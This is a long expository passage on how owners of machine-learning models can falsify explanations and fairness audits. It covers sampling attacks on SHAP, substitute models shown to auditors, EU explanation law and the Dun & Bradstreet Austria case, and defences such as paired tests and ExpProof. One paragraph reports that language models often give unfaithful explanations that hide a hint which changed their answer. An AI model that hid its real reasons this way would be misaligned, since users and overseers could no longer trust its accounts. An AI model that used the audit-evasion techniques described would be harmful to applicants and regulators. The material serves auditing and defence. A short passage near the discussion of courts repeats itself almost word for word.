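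But for privacy reasons, the auditor and the lender have agreed that the lender will supply only a sample of each group. The lender picks the women honestly. Among the men, it replaces everyone who earns between 30,000 and 50,000 with men who earn more. Both the removed men and their replacements get loans, so the approval rate in the sample is still 70%. The score for sex shrinks to −0.1, and income now gets the other −0.1, even though men and women earn the same in the full records.

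The lender hasn't changed the model or any record, and the auditor can reproduce the scores with standard software. A small sample wouldn't look odd either, because the software picks 100 comparison records at random when it receives more than 100.

A real model has many features and outputs a probability, so the company needs a program to choose the men. Laberge and colleagues give each man a weight, which sets how likely he is to enter the sample, and look for the weights that minimise

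size of the sex score + λ · W.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's outputs for the selected men and for all men. The method adapts the stealthy sampling of Fukuchi and colleagues, but changes the gap's apparent cause instead of hiding the gap. The company tries many values of λ, draws 100 samples for each, and runs the auditor's tests on them. It keeps the lowest score among the values of λ whose samples the tests catch less than 10% of the time.

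The researchers ran 46 attacks on neural networks, random forests and XGBoost models, with 200 records from each group:

| Data set | Sensitive feature | Median fall in its score |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | about 90% |
| Bank Marketing | age | about 90% |
| Adult Income | sex | about 50% |
| Communities and Crime | share of white residents | about 50% |

In one example from Adult Income, sex dropped from the feature that counted most against women to sixth place. Repeatedly drawing unmanipulated samples and keeping the best one was much less effective in the same computing time. So was an older attack by Baniecki and Biecek, which alters the comparison records themselves. It often produced records of unrealistic people, and the tests frequently detected it.

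The tests consistently failed to detect the new attack. One compared the spread of the model's outputs in the sample with that of the whole group, and the other compared the averages. Together they wrongly flagged at most 5% of honest samples, as intended.

But these tests were weak for this purpose because they looked only at outputs. In the lender's case, about 20 of every 100 women in the samples would earn between 30,000 and 50,000, and none of the men would. The auditor has both samples and could notice this by comparing incomes. The company had also tuned its samples to pass these tests, so the results don't show how it would do on a test it didn't expect.

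The attack has other limits. The figures are averages over a whole group, not explanations of individual refusals. The basic version also hides only one feature. When the researchers tried to hide sex, marital status and relationship together on Adult Income, two of the three scores fell considerably and the third stayed about the same or grew slightly. The attack also applies only to versions of SHAP that ignore correlations between features, although this includes most versions in the standard software.

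The defences against artificial records wouldn't help against this attack, since the model behaves the same way on every record. Baniecki and Biecek list it among the attacks that no published defence addresses.

### Where the three families break down

LIME could be classed as a surrogate because it fits a simple model to a complicated one. But it gives readers scores for one person, which they can't apply to other people as rules or use to compute a gap between groups. The exact version of SHAP produces the same kind of explanation as Kernel SHAP without fitting a surrogate.

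These scores are most like saliency maps, which also score each part of an input. LIME's scores appear as a coloured overlay on a photograph and as a list of numbers for a loan decision. Noppel therefore groups LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM together as feature attribution. The image family would make more sense as a family of feature scores, although feature visualisations would then need a separate category because they don't score anything.

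The family of examples is too broad. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) lists four classes of explanation: local, global, prototype-based (which explains through typical cases) and counterfactual. Separating the last two is sensible, because a counterfactual describes an imaginary applicant and a sample consists of real ones. An owner has to retrain the model to falsify a counterfactual search, but only has to pick records to falsify a sample.

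A published sample is arguably evidence about fairness rather than an explanation, so Baniecki and Biecek classify the sampling attack by Fukuchi and colleagues as an attack on fairness metrics. It belongs here mainly because an owner would use it for the same purpose as a manipulated explanation. The distinction also matters little to a cheater, since the attack by Laberge and colleagues uses a selected sample to falsify an explanation.

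### Sorting attacks by what the owner changes

The main alternative is to sort attacks by what the attacker changes, as Baniecki and Biecek do (data, model or explanation). Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish changes to the input, the model and the whole system that produces decisions and explanations. Noppel's dissertation adds changes to the training data as a fourth type. The attacks described so far come out as follows:

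| Attack | Family | Baniecki and Biecek | Noppel and Wressnegger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-looking rule list | surrogate | model | system |
| Misleading bail surrogate | surrogate | explanation | system |
| Selected sample of decisions | example | data | not covered |
| Model trained to mislead a counterfactual search | example | model | model and input |
| Retraining to change saliency maps | image | model | model |
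| Altered photograph | image | data | input |
| Innocent behaviour on artificial records | none | model | model or system |
| Selected comparison records | none | data | not covered |

These schemes have unclear boundaries too. The rule lists from LaundryML and the bail surrogates of Lakkaraju and Bastani are both misleading summaries of an unfair model, yet Baniecki and Biecek classify one as a change to the model and the other as a change to the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger cite the attack on LIME and SHAP once as model manipulation and once as system manipulation. Either label is defensible, because the attack looks like a single model to someone who can only query it, although its code contains two models and a detector. Neither scheme has an obvious place for a lender that sends one of several true counterfactuals, because the lender alters nothing.

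Sorting by what changes is still the better guide to defences. An auditor who picks the records herself stops the owner from selecting either the sample or the comparison records, although the first manipulation affects a set of examples and the second a set of scores. Smoothing makes it harder to manipulate a saliency map through the photograph, but it can't help if the owner has chosen the data. The three families are more useful to somebody who has just received an explanation, because they indicate what it could misstate or leave out. For example, a rule list can misstate the gap between groups, and a counterfactual can leave out that sex would have changed the decision.

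Neither approach deals well with language models, which now routinely explain their answers in words. The model that gives the answer also writes the explanation, so there is no surrogate, example or map to examine. Research from 2025 and 2026 has generally found that these explanations are often unfaithful, meaning they don't reflect what determined the answer. In a typical test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. Models often switch to that answer and justify it without mentioning the hint. An owner might be able to produce such omissions without a technical attack, by instructing the model never to give an applicant's sex as a reason.

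## The European right to an explanation and who chooses the explanation

In the European Union, two laws give people the right to an explanation when an algorithm turns them down for credit: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the newer AI Act. Neither law prescribes a method such as SHAP or a counterfactual search, so the company that owes the explanation initially chooses the method. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, set out what the GDPR requires.

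### A refusal over ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer (CK in the judgment) a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how the assessment worked.

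Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting" in it. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to tell her no more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that she couldn't understand from this information how the company had arrived at its prediction. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing further, so CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused because it thought the company had done enough, and she sued in the Vienna Administrative Court.

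According to the Vienna court, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK showed that her credit standing was very good, while the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court saw "clear indications" that the information was false. It feared that the right to information would be useless if people couldn't check what a company told them, because any company could give incorrect answers.

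The court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value (all ages from 30 to 39, say)

The expert also wanted CK to get a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK would need this list because many different formulas can produce any one score. Suppose a 30-year-old woman gets 40 points. The company tells her that 20 are for her age and 20 for her address, and that sex doesn't count. This explanation fits her score even if the company secretly gives men 30 extra points. She could discover the lie only from other people's scores, for instance if a man of the same age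 at a similar address got 70.

### What the Court of Justice requires

The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The main purpose is to let her contest the decision. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it.

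Sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation wouldn't be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could instead accept an explanation of how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court didn't call it that.

The Court didn't decide whether Dun & Bradstreet had misinformed CK. It said that if the mismatch was real, the company had to explain the difference between the two results and how it had reached the one that counted. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court must decide the dispute.

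The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself. The Court of Justice included no such requirement in its answer. It ruled that a company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't settle the question in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. CK might therefore never see the list of other people's scores, even if a judge examined it.

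### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's site for the law, sets out a second right to an explanation. It covers a different set of decisions:

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | ones based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
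| Who must explain | whoever controls the use of the data | the organisation that uses the system |
| What it must explain | the procedure and principles actually applied | the system's role in the decision procedure, and the main elements of the decision |

The list of high-risk systems includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants, decide on school admissions or price life and health insurance. It would cover our lender's loan model, but might not cover the model that scores photographs of houses, because that model assesses the property and not the borrower.

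Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It should therefore matter most when a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI system, since the GDPR's right covers only solely automated decisions. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, insists that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

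The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act seems to apply already, though its start date is hard to establish. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but that most of the rules for listed high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027. Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments don't change the dates of obligations they don't address.

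However, the postponed part includes Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that the legislators named the chapters to postpone and left Article 86 out. The applicant's reading follows the wording of the timetable more closely, but the lender would still have a reasonable case.

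The GDPR might change too. In the summer of 2026, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

### Which explanations would satisfy the two laws

A counterfactual is the safest choice under the GDPR because the Court of Justice suggested something like it. But the lender's letter to applicant 7 would probably not be enough. It says only that the lender would have approved her at 50,000, and doesn't tell her that the lender also used her sex.

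The lender could add to the letter a list of every input to its model, including sex. The applicant would then know that the model used her sex, but not that she was refused the loan because of it. A judge who took "procedure and principles actually applied" literally should reject this letter too, because it doesn't say that the procedure the lender applied holds women to a stricter standard.

A surrogate is easier to read than the model, but it fits the judgment poorly because it describes a procedure that the company didn't apply. A rule list might still satisfy Article 86, which requires only the "main elements" of a decision. A sample of other people's decisions would do little for an individual under either law, since it doesn't show how the company treated her own data.

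Feature scores from LIME or SHAP could plausibly count as the main elements of a decision. Under the GDPR, an applicant would learn from them which of her data mattered but not what the criteria were. A saliency map has the same weakness and is harder to put into words. None of these methods can show the AI system's role in the wider procedure, such as whether a loan officer may overrule the score, so the company has to explain that separately.

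In practice, the company chooses the explanation method. The Court of Justice cites official guidelines under which the company should find "simple ways" to convey its reasons or criteria. The organisation that must give the explanation under Article 86 may have bought its system from a seller that had already built in a particular explanation method. An applicant can complain that an explanation is inadequate, and a court can agree, but neither law lets her choose the method.

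### The argument from adversarial contexts

Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom defeats the purpose of the explanation whenever the company's interests oppose the applicant's. They wrote while the AI Act was still a draft, but the final text also leaves the choice open.

Their argument starts from the legal purpose of explanations, which is to give people justified trust in a system and help them contest a decision or do better next time. An explanation serves these purposes only if it is true. Someone who explains decisions to the same people for years has a reason to be truthful, because those people will stop trusting explanations that turn out wrong. But a bank typically sends a rejected applicant only one letter, so it has little to lose from giving a false explanation.

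A complicated model's decision has no single true reason. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches measure different things, and nothing about the model determines which one gives the right explanation. The company can therefore choose the method, its settings, the model and the comparison data, and each choice can change the explanation.

Bordt and colleagues illustrate this with small experiments. They used four methods to explain one prediction on the Adult Income data. SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first of twelve features, while scores based on DiCE gave the most to the ninth. On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP explained the two models differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the comparison data from one group to both moved almost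 all the credit from one feature to another.

Researchers trained a model on a breast cancer data set to 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on random labels, from which it could learn nothing useful. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart.

These experiments mostly show explanations of individual cases, so they establish that lenders have some freedom to choose an explanation, but they don't measure how much a typical lender has. Brughmans and colleagues' comparison of ten methods on 40 data sets is better evidence of how much.

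Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner can't easily fix the problem. To check whether an explanation matches the model, she has to be able to query the model, in which case she might as well test it directly. Even with the source code and training data, she couldn't prove that the company should have chosen a different explanation method or a different model of similar accuracy. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to give companies this discretion has to forbid black boxes in such settings and require simpler models. They expect simple models to be harder to misrepresent, but say that research still has to confirm this.

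### How far courts can answer the argument

The strongest reply is that courts and authorities supervise how companies explain themselves. They can demand the formula and data behind an explanation and penalise a company that lies.

The judgment supports much of this. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority may obtain all the information it needs for its work, and since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a company can't withhold material from the authority by calling it a trade secret. With the items on the expert's list, an authority could recalculate CK's score and check whether the company's account was true. This would also catch a lender that makes decisions with one model and explains them with another. People can also go to court themselves and claim compensation.

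An authority could use the items on the expert's list to recalculate CK's score and check whether the company's account was true. The same check would catch a lender that uses one model to make decisions and another to explain them. People can also go to court themselves and claim compensation.

The expert's list also suggests that Dun & Bradstreet's score may be fairly simple, with a value for each factor and a formula that combines them. If so, there is one correct account of how it works, and Bordt and colleagues' claim that no true reason exists doesn't apply, because it is about complicated models. A court that enforces the right strictly might push some companies towards simpler models.

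But supervision was very slow. CK had the data protection authority and a final court ruling on her side by October 2019, yet she was still trying to get her explanation in February 2025. Few people would persist that long over a contract worth 10 euros a month. Less than two weeks after the judgment, on 11 March, the authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to make companies aware of the right.

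Penalties for false explanations don't apply to a company that chooses among true ones. If a lender tries several SHAP settings and sends the most convenient result, every number in it is correct. A judge can ask whether that result describes the procedure "actually applied", but the results the lender discarded would describe it too. Courts could reduce this freedom by making companies commit to a method in advance, which would also limit the cherry-picking of counterfactuals, but the Court of Justice didn't require that.

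Bordt and colleagues would add that an authority with all this material no longer needs the explanation. That seems too strong. CK's case looked suspicious because Dun & Bradstreet had committed itself to an explanation that contradicted the refusal. An authority can't test every model, and such contradictions could help it decide which to investigate. The reply therefore works well against outright lies, provided somebody pursues them, but does little against explanations that are true but carefully selected.

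### Evidence from real disputes

CK's case resembles the trick of deciding with one model and explaining with another, but it doesn't prove that Dun & Bradstreet did this on purpose. The Court of Justice left it to the Vienna court to establish whether there was a mismatch. It also raised the possibility that the company had merely failed to give CK the profile it had prepared for the phone operator. In that case, she would have received an explanation of a score that played no part in the refusal, even if nobody meant to mislead her.

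The Earnest settlement in Massachusetts is similar in this respect, since the state alleged that Earnest gave applicants inaccurate reasons, but not that it planned to deceive them. Neither dispute involved a retrained model or a doctored surrogate. Evidence for those techniques comes from researchers' experiments, which show what a model's owner could do but not how often owners do it.

Court records are a poor guide to how common such manipulation is, because people who don't notice it have no reason to sue. A refusal letter with a well-chosen counterfactual looks like any other, and CK might never have suspected anything if her information had shown mediocre credit. But a company may have little need for sophisticated methods. Training a model to mislead a counterfactual search takes expertise and leaves code that a court could demand. Dun & Bradstreet offered one vague sentence about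 equal weighting and claimed a trade secret, and more than five years after CK won in court, she was still waiting for a proper explanation.

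## What an auditor needs in order to check each kind of explanation

A rejected applicant like CK has only the explanation of her own rejection. An auditor can demand more, and what to demand depends on the kind of explanation the owner supplies. The table below has separate rows for published samples and counterfactuals because an auditor has to check them differently. It also has a row for LIME and SHAP scores, which fit none of the three families.

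| Explanation | What the owner can alter | What the auditor must control | What can stay hidden even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | The surrogate's rules, and the cases that measure its fidelity | The query data: her own cases, with each person's group, run through both model and surrogate | Whether the owner deliberately picked the fairest-looking of several equally faithful surrogates |
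| Sample of decisions | Which records it publishes | The draw: she picks the records from a complete list | Applications missing from the list |
| Counterfactual | The model, the search and the choice of answer | The procedure, ranking rule and seeds, all fixed in advance | Options the owner tried and dropped before declaring its procedure |
| Saliency map | The model's weights and the image | The weights and the images | A map falsified by retraining, if the images are too large for the projection defence |
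| LIME or SHAP scores | The model's behaviour on artificial records, and the comparison records | Both sets of records | A model that still recognises her artificial records |

### An audit of the lender

Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to our lender. Incomes are again spread evenly from 0 to 100,000, half the applicants are women, and the model approves men with incomes of at least 30,000 and women with incomes of at least 50,000. The lender has published a surrogate with a single cut-off at 40,000, and a sample in which men and women are approved at equal rates.

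The auditor ignores the sample and picks 200 application numbers from the complete list. About 70 of the 100 men and about 50 of the 100 women got a loan. With 100 people in each group, the standard deviation of the gap is about 0.07, so a gap of 0.2 is unlikely to be due to chance. It could still have an innocent cause, such as a difference in income between the men and women.

Next she runs each of the 200 records through the model twice, once as a man and once as a woman, with everything else unchanged. The answer changes for about 40 of them, namely everyone who earns between 30,000 and 50,000. So the model itself sets a higher income threshold for women.

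The surrogate refuses ten men whom the model approved and approves ten women whom the model refused. All twenty errors shrink the gap between men's and women's approval rates. Because the surrogate's fidelity is 90% for each sex, an auditor who compared only those two percentages would find nothing wrong. A test of subgroup fidelity that separates the two kinds of error would reveal the problem.

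The refusal letters are harder to fault because they all follow the distance rule that the lender declared years ago. Under that rule they never mention sex, so the auditor can only object to the rule itself.

For the model that scores photographs of houses, she needs the weights, so that she can compute smoothed maps herself from photographs that she brings along. She can also paint over the parked cars and score the photograph again. If the score drops a lot although the map shows the cars as dark, the map is probably wrong. (A painted-over street looks slightly unnatural, so a small drop would prove little.)

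The auditor found the discrimination through the paired test, without using any explanation, much as Bordt and colleagues would have predicted. The auditor learned from checking the explanations that the lender had misdescribed its model, which is a separate and perhaps more deliberate offence.

Most of these steps work only if the lender answers the auditor's queries with the same model that decides on real loans. The lender could instead connect her to a substitute that approves everyone at 40,000 or above. The paired test would then find nothing, and the surrogate would have a fidelity of 100%.

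The 200 records would still expose the lender, because about 20 of the real decisions contradict the substitute. The lender would have to falsify those decisions too, but it can't falsify the letters that applicants already have at home. The model refused women who earn between 40,000 and 50,000, and the substitute approves them. These women make up one in eight of all refused applicants, so 23 randomly chosen refusal letters have a 95% chance of including at least one that contradicts the substitute (1 − 0.875²³ ≈ 0.95).

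### Why one explanation can't expose a lie

Without an auditor, applicants who see only their own decisions may be unable to tell that an explanation is false. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares them to people outside a nightclub. A bouncer turns a man away because of his skin colour but tells him that the club doesn't admit people in white shoes. The man is wearing white shoes, so everything he can observe fits the explanation. To find out that it is false, he would have to see somebody else walk in with white shoes.

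In the formal version, a company's model C uses both legitimate and forbidden features, and outputs y for a customer. The company then invents a second model, C′, which uses only the legitimate features and also outputs y for this customer, and explains C′ instead of C. Such a model is very easy to find, because it only has to agree with C about one person, and exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on the legitimate features output y for her.

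With a decision tree, the company doesn't even have to search. It follows the customer's path down the tree and deletes every question about a forbidden feature. A woman earning 45,000 goes through our lender's model like this:

> Is the applicant a woman? Yes.  
> Does she earn 50,000 or more? No. Refuse.

Without the first question, the explanation is a simple income rule that fits her case perfectly. A man with the same income gets an equally simple rule with a threshold of 30,000.

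Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they have the same legitimate features but got different decisions. Comparing the two cases exposes a false explanation, because legitimate features alone can't account for the difference. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a model has such a pair exactly when it uses a forbidden feature. An auditor who tried every possible input would therefore always catch a discriminatory model, but there are far too many inputs, so she has to test pairs at random and may not find an incoherent one.

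To see how long this takes, researchers trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset and treated four of its features as forbidden. They took 50 people whom the networks hadn't seen, replaced each person's values for the forbidden features with those of the other 49 people in turn, and counted how often the decision changed.

| Features exchanged | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for 99% confidence |
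|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 |

The figures in the last column look too high. If 4.25% of pairs are incoherent, the chance of finding none in n tries is 0.9575ⁿ, which falls to 1% at about 106 pairs, not 160. Either number is unrealistic for a single customer, especially since a company can block anybody who sends too many queries, but a few hundred queries is a modest number for an auditor.

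Nobody built these networks to discriminate, so it isn't surprising that few decisions changed. If an auditor compares men and women who match on everything else, the share of incoherent pairs is at least as large as the gap between the men's and women's approval rates. With our lender's gap of 0.2, checking 21 random pairs gives her a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one. Milder discrimination takes more pairs to find, so 21 pairs without an incoherent one don't clear a company that might discriminate in one case out of a hundred.

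An auditor comparing letters to real applicants will rarely find two people who match on every legitimate feature. An explanation is more useful to the auditor if it states a general rule. If a lender writes "we refuse everyone who earns under 50,000", any approved applicant below that income contradicts the rule, whatever her other features. A counterfactual commits the lender to much less because it describes only one person.

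### Checking the audited model against the deployed one

Auditors usually have to announce an audit in advance, which gives the owner time to prepare a substitute model, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025). *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* cites a precedent outside AI: Volkswagen built cars that detected an emissions test and ran cleanly only during the test.

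Online platforms often give auditors a separate interface, and it doesn't always match what users see. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* cites a comparison from the 2024 European Parliament elections, in which researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public pages. The researchers could notice the discrepancies only because they had a second source, though the discrepancies don't prove that TikTok meant to mislead anybody.

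The same paper shows how to use a second source that doesn't contain exactly the same information as the first. On a recruitment site, for example, the audit interface may have a field for sex, while the public site only has CVs with names. The auditor can guess sex from the last letter of the first name, which was right for 94.2% of the French names in the experiment. Wrong guesses will produce some mismatches even if the platform is honest, about 127 · 0.058 ≈ 7 in 127 comparisons, so the auditor should suspect manipulation only if she counts more than about a dozen.

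The researchers simulated this with a model trained on Adult Income that approved women at 0.24 times the rate for men. On the audit interface, the platform changed 32% of women's refusals to approvals, enough to raise the ratio to about 0.8 and pass the fairness test. With 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries, the auditor caught the platform 70% of the time.

That is lower than one might expect. The platform altered only women's refusals, so many comparisons probably involved answers it had left alone. If 32% of all the compared answers had been false, there would have been about 43 mismatches, and the auditor would hardly ever have missed them.

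The auditor must also find out for herself how reliable her guesses are, for instance from a census. If the platform supplied this figure, it could claim that a third of the comparisons normally fail, which would make 43 mismatches look ordinary. The public site is useful only if the platform doesn't recognise her there. She can make herself harder to recognise by switching internet addresses and behaving like an ordinary user.

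Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (a partly overlapping group) study an auditor who cannot get any genuine decisions but has a labelled data set, meaning records with the correct answers attached. She sends the records to the audit interface and counts the errors. If the owner has changed many answers to look fair, there should be more errors than a good model would make, so she treats the owner as dishonest when the errors exceed some threshold.

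They prove that this works only if the data stay secret, so a public benchmark is no use. An owner who knows which sets of answers the auditor would find plausible can pick one that is also fair.

An owner who doesn't know the data can still hide unfairness quite well by changing as few answers as possible. Software for repairing unfair models solves the same problem, so the owner can download it and use it to cheat. In tests of four such methods on census records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, an owner could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points.

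More queries didn't reliably help the auditor. The researchers set her threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained, and gave her up to 5,000 records. The unfairness that an owner could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four set-ups they show, predicting whether a person in a photograph is smiling. That task is easy, so good models all make about the same number of errors, and extra errors are noticeable. On harder tasks, an honest owner's model is wrong in 10–20% of cases, and a cheating owner can hide its changes among those errors. Some of the changes may even correct a mistake.

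This method would be difficult to use for loans because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the auditor can collect real refusal letters, comparing them with what the audit interface returns seems better.

### Proving which model produced an explanation

Cryptography offers another way to catch a substitute. Yadav and colleagues built ExpProof so that an owner can prove that it used one fixed model for its decisions and its explanations, without showing that model to anyone. It works in three steps:

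1. The lender publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the lender can't find other weights that would fit it.
2. An applicant sends in her record. The lender returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which is a piece of data that shows that the lender did a certain calculation correctly and gives away nothing else about the model.
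3. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published string.

LIME uses randomly altered copies of the applicant's record, and a dishonest lender might try many sets of copies until one gave an explanation it liked. ExpProof prevents this by having the lender commit to a secret random number beforehand. The applicant then sends another number, and the sum of the two determines the copies, so neither side can control them. The same method ought to work for the seeds of a counterfactual search, although ExpProof covers only LIME.

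Proofs of this kind are slow, so the researchers save time by not redoing the whole calculation. LIME has to find the weighted sum that best fits the model. The proof shows only that the lender's solution is within a small margin of the best possible one, which is easier than finding that solution again.

They tested standard LIME and a variant called BorderLIME, which first looks for a similar record with the opposite decision and explains the model there. The average costs for neural networks were:

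| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

One server could prove about 1,200 explanations a day at 1.17 minutes each, which would be enough for many lenders. But the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, the random forests had five or six trees, and each explanation used only 300 altered copies, so these times are a poor guide to how long a large model would take. Converting the neural networks to a format that the proof software accepts also lowered their accuracy by about one point.

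ExpProof stops a lender from deciding with one model and explaining with another, from using different models for different applicants, and from secretly changing the model after an audit. If the commitment includes LIME's settings, the lender can't change those either. These protections require everyone to check against the same public commitment. If the lender could give each applicant a different one, it could commit to one model for men and another for women.

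ExpProof does not stop attacks that mislead the explanation method itself. As Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, an owner can train a model to discriminate and yet produce harmless explanations, and ExpProof would then correctly prove that LIME gives a harmless explanation of that model. An owner could therefore still use a model that discriminates on real records but not on LIME's artificial ones, at least if it were trained as a single network. ExpProof makes the network's layout public, so an auditor might notice a separate detector attached to two models.

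To stop fooling attacks, the owner would also have to prove how it trained the model. These attacks usually add an extra term to the training objective, and a proof that the owner trained the model on a declared objective would rule that out. Researchers have built proofs of training, but ExpProof doesn't include one.

Adoption is another obstacle. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe cryptographic methods as intrusive and technically restrictive for platforms, and *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* adds that regulation doesn't currently provide for zero-knowledge proofs. The two papers share authors and promote a competing approach, so their criticism may be a little harsh.

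### How much access auditors should have

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that this is the minimum access an informative audit needs, and that it carries fewer risks than fuller access. They also write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the audited system is the deployed one, and a cheating owner would give the auditor a different system.

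Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have two further kinds of access. White-box access lets them see a model's inner workings, including its weights and gradients, and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, such as the training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. The paper is mainly about large general-purpose systems, but much of its argument applies more widely. Nobody can try every input, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

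For checking explanations, access to the code may be more useful than access to the weights. With the weights, an auditor can compute smoothed or projected saliency maps. With the training code, she could see the extra term that an owner used to falsify the maps or mislead a counterfactual search, and in the source code she could find a detector that switches between two models. A dishonest owner could hand over doctored code, but that code would have to generate the deployed model, and producing it is much more work than producing a false explanation.

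An auditor who gets a model's weights and computes a plain gradient map can be fooled as badly as anyone else. Both Heo and colleagues and Anders and colleagues falsified gradients by retraining models, while the models' answers stayed nearly the same. Casper and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they say that white-box access improves explanations because it allows gradient-based methods.

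Owners object that auditors could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

- Technical: the auditor runs her tests on the owner's servers and can't copy the weights. She could develop the tests on a mock model first and then submit them to be run on the real one.
- Physical: she works in a secure room on the owner's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.
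- Legal: she has duties of confidentiality and must avoid conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

They add that a company's own employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees. This is a good answer to the worry about leaks. A secure room seems to be enough for a lender with an ordinary loan model.

The safeguards create a different problem, because an auditor who works on the owner's servers again depends on the owner to show her the right model. In interviews for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), auditors already distrusted interfaces that companies control, and one complained that Reddit and Twitter had started charging for access, in Twitter's case "astronomical" amounts. A commitment like ExpProof's would help. If the lender has published a string for the model that makes its decisions, the auditor in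 the secure room can check that the weights she is shown produce the same string.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the explanation. For a surrogate or a sample of decisions, black-box access is mostly enough if she also has real decisions from an independent source. For saliency maps and for models trained to mislead a search, she should ask for the weights and the training code.

### Requiring models that people can read

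Regulators could avoid much of this problem by not accepting black boxes. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations added. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* cites her proposal as a way to avoid opaque, easily manipulated systems.

A company can easily lie about its model's decisions if it only explains them individually instead of publishing the whole model. Le Merrer and Trédan showed this with decision trees, a standard example of a readable model. Each customer saw only one path through the tree, so the company could prune the tree differently for each customer.

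If our lender has to publish one complete rule for all applicants, lying becomes much riskier. Suppose it publishes the cut-off at 40,000 as its actual model but secretly keeps using its old one. A woman who earns 45,000 and is refused can tell that the lender broke the published rule, without needing a second applicant, an auditor or a proof. One applicant in twenty would be in her position.

A published model can still discriminate through proxies for sex or race, such as postcodes. Anyone can see that the model uses postcodes, but an auditor needs data about the groups to find out how this affects each one. The owner can also choose, from many equally accurate simple models, the one that suits it best, although everyone can then see which model it chose.

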